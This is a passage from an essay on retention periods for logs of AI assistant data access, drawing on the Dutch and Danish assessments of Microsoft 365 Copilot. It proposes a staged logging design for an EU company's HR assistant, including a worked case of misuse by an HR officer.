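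| Incident or study | Days from first access to discovery | Shortest common period that covers the first day |
|---|---|---|
| WorkOS | 5 | 30 days |
| Mandiant, median | 11 | 30 days |
| Mandiant, median when an outsider reports it | 26 | 30 days, with four to spare |
| Medicare portal, until agency staff saw OpenAI's email | 84 | 90 days, with six to spare |
| IBM, mean | 181 | 365 days |

IBM's mean is one day longer than the 180 days that Microsoft's standard audit log keeps entries. A few breaches that go unnoticed for years can raise a mean far above the median. Mandiant's cases also include ransomware attacks, in which the attackers reveal themselves. Neither study covers agents that read too much while working for a company's own staff. Those cases probably take longer to discover because no attacker announces them.

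It is reasonable to keep the record of who read whose data for about a year. France's CNIL recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep access logs for six months to a year. However, a company that keeps them for only 12 months won't be able to explain an incident discovered more than a year after it happened.

Instead of keeping everything for 12 months, staged retention sets a separate period for each item in the log, with the most revealing items deleted first. Prompt text is mainly useful in the first days, while someone is working out what went wrong. Months later, the company mostly needs to know whose data the agent read and who saw it. After a year, it may only want to know whether one version of the agent read more bank details than the last, which it can learn from totals with no names or codes.

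### The Dutch assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot

A company can set these periods only for its own logs. The supplier of an assistant also records how people use it, and the Netherlands has spent two years arguing with Microsoft about those records.

In December 2024, two bodies published a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot: SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, and SLM Rijk, the government office that negotiates with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The Dutch technology news site Computable reports that SURF's document ran to 213 pages and described seven groups of smaller risks alongside four high ones. The information security service for Dutch municipalities, IBD (2025), explains the four:

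- When a user asked for their data, Microsoft returned incomplete and incomprehensible results about their use of Copilot.
- Copilot could generate wrong or incomplete personal data, and users were too likely not to notice.
- Microsoft did not document exactly which personal data it collected about the use of Copilot.
- Microsoft could keep pseudonymised usage data for as long as the user remained a customer, plus 180 days. For a long-serving municipal employee that could exceed ten years, which made it more likely that someone could work out whose data it was.

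Three of the four concern Microsoft's records of the people using Copilot. SURF advised institutions not to permit Copilot, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025). In its memo *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), SLM Rijk told government departments that they could not yet use Copilot lawfully, but allowed existing pilots to continue if they were small, well supervised and not aimed at processing personal data.

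Microsoft responded with a letter, which Belghmidi published in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. Microsoft promised that by 4 April 2025 it would adopt a policy of keeping personal data in diagnostic records for no more than 18 months. It also promised a guide to reading the results of access requests, and more detail about the types of data collected. The 18-month limit doesn't apply to data that Microsoft keeps for security or other legitimate legal purposes. De Ranitz wrote in *Microsoft Update* that the company believed it had dealt with all four concerns before the deadline.

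SURF partly agreed. *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education*, which the consultancy Privacy Company carried out in September 2025, reports two medium risks and nine low ones.

| High risk in December 2024 | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Incomplete answers to access requests | Low |
| Poor documentation of the data Microsoft collects | Low |
| Wrong or incomplete personal data in answers | Medium |
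| Long retention of pseudonymised usage data | Medium |

The low ratings depend on institutions taking the recommended measures, such as blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine. Privacy Company also warned that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little. SURF replaced its advice against Copilot with advice to use it cautiously and weigh the risks of each use.

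Some of the improvement came from explanation alone. According to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*, Microsoft explained that some fields in its answers to access requests were empty because it did not collect that data. The testers had found 208 types of telemetry event, which are automatic reports that software sends to its maker. Microsoft said it might need the data for the full 18-month retention period, for the purposes agreed with customers. A customer could shorten that period only by deleting the user's account or leaving Microsoft 365, and neither option helps an employee who still works there.

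SLM Rijk and SURF have since reassessed Copilot. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser reported for Microsoft on 27 May 2026 that the two organisations' recommendation was unchanged and that the same two medium risks remained. Microsoft says the 18-month limit complies with data minimisation because diagnostic data keeps the service secure, up to date and working as expected, and does not include customer data. In *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*, Kuipers (2026) reported that SURF still saw some privacy risks in September 2026. The University of Twente was nevertheless preparing a pilot with 250 staff, partly because many already used AI tools that the university did not provide.

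Microsoft has a fair case for keeping some diagnostic data for 17 months, since a fault or an attack can take months to trace. But all 208 types of event are unlikely to be equally useful after that long, so a published retention period for each type would be better than a single limit. Leaving out customer data doesn't remove the risk of identifying someone, because a detailed record of when they used which feature can still point to them.

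These records matter to the customer because, under the GDPR, an employer remains responsible for personal data that a supplier processes on its behalf. The employer has to tell employees what happens to the data, limit storage and answer requests for copies, and it can't do these properly without knowing what the supplier keeps. Privacy-Web's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* notes that the Dutch government's contract makes Microsoft a processor, a company that handles data only on the customer's instructions. In the article's interpretation, the 2024 assessment showed that Microsoft was also processing data outside those instructions.

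Some proposed remedies would increase monitoring. IBD's measures for dealing with inaccurate answers include keeping audit logs and checking samples of users' conversations. Another measure is to withhold Copilot licences from accounts that can open sensitive data such as HR records. This keeps personnel files out of both companies' logs, but it prevents the HR department from using Copilot.

Denmark chose a narrower restriction. The state's assessment, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) by Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, covers an internal support chat that gives general guidance on matters such as holiday rules and collective agreements, but excludes personnel cases. It lists 11 risks, including the misuse of Copilot to profile its users, and has a separate section on the legal basis for reviewing personal data in the audit log. It rates the overall risk as low to medium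 once safeguards are in place. Each public authority still has to add an analysis of its own use, as do customers who start from the template in Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025).

### A design for an HR assistant

An assistant that gives only general guidance needs very little logging, but one that opens personnel files is a harder case. Suppose a company in the EU with 12,000 employees has an HR assistant that uses delegated access. Employees ask about their own leave and pay, managers ask about their teams, and 40 HR officers can ask about anyone if they enter the number of an open HR case. The assistant handles 2,000 sessions a day.

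| Stage | What the company stores | How long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text buffer | Questions and answers, encrypted | 72 hours | Nobody, unless an alert or complaint preserves the session |
| Detailed log | Codes for the user and the employees concerned, case number, field names, result, destination, exact time | 90 days | Two security analysts |
| Reduced log | The same items, but with the date only | Until 12 months after the read | An investigator with a registered incident |
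| Incident file | Log entries and text from the sessions under investigation | Until the investigation and any legal claim end | The investigator and one company lawyer |
| Statistics | Monthly totals for each field and version of the assistant | Three years | The assistant's owner |

Seventy-two hours is long enough for someone who gets a colleague's salary by mistake on Friday evening to report it on Monday morning. The buffer holds about 6,000 conversations, compared with 360,000 if the company kept them for 180 days. Some will mention illness, so keeping them even this briefly requires one of the special legal conditions for health data. If the company can't identify one, it should rely on the log and on screenshots from whoever reports the problem instead of using the buffer.

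The log keeps the exact time of each read for only 90 days. After that, the time rarely helps an investigation, but a year of exact times would show which managers work late.

The company can store even less when employees read only their own records. The gateway first checks the field names against the assistant's task statement and adds them to the monthly totals. It then stores the entry as "own record", without the fields, so the log doesn't show that an employee looked up her own sick pay. If an attacker later steals her login, the company won't know which of her fields the attacker saw and will have to assume it was all of them. The company doesn't need to log reads of general policies under a user's code, since everyone may read them.

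To turn a code back into a name, the investigator submits the incident number and a reason to the lawyer, who holds the key and must approve the request. Both must also agree before anyone opens preserved text. The software records each request in a log that neither can edit, and the works council, if there is one, receives a list of the requests every quarter. If an investigation finds misuse, HR receives the findings but no access to the logs.

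Employees see a notice before they first use the assistant:

> We record whose HR records this assistant opens for you, and when, under a code instead of your name. We delete your questions and its answers after 72 hours, unless an alert or a complaint makes us keep that conversation. Two people must agree before anyone can read it or connect the code to you. Your manager cannot see these records, and we do not use them to judge your performance. The company that supplies the assistant keeps its own usage data for up to 18 months.

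The last sentence is written for a supplier with the same limit as Microsoft, and the company would have to mention any exceptions to that limit. A longer notice should give the legal basis and explain how to object or ask for a copy.

Suppose an employee then asks for a copy of all her data. The company normally has one month to reply. On the day her request arrives, it should copy her conversations out of the buffer, because they would otherwise expire before anyone looked at them. The lawyer works out her code, and the company searches the log twice, once for sessions in which she was the user and once for sessions in which someone else's assistant read her record.

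For the second group, the reply gives dates and purposes, following the Pankki S ruling. An entry might tell an employee that on 14 March the assistant read her leave entitlement to answer a question about her team's leave. The entry doesn't name the user, but this does little to protect her manager's identity, because only her manager could have asked that question. The company has to consider the manager's rights before it sends the entry. It also has to check whether any incident file mentions the employee, remove other people's data from what it sends, and ask the supplier for the usage data the supplier holds about her.

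Deleting text early makes all this easier. If the company kept every prompt for 180 days, it might have to search 360,000 conversations for colleagues' remarks about her.

### A case this design would miss

Suppose one of the HR officers is handling parental leave for a colleague who is her former partner and has recently moved. She asks the assistant for the colleague's new address, which she needs for a letter about the leave, but she also uses it to turn up at the colleague's home.

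No alert fires because she entered a valid case number, read one record and retrieved a field that the case required. The colleague waits four months before complaining because she isn't sure how her former partner found her. By then the text is gone. The reduced log shows that three HR officers retrieved the address during those months, all for legitimate cases. The company can reveal their names and question them, but it can't tell from the log whether any of them misused what they read.

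Full prompts might have helped if the officer had also asked something the case didn't require, such as whether anyone else was registered at the address. If she asked only for the address, her prompt would look as innocent as the log entry. The company could have prevented this incident by not letting HR officers handle the files of people they are close to, but that depends on the officer declaring the relationship.
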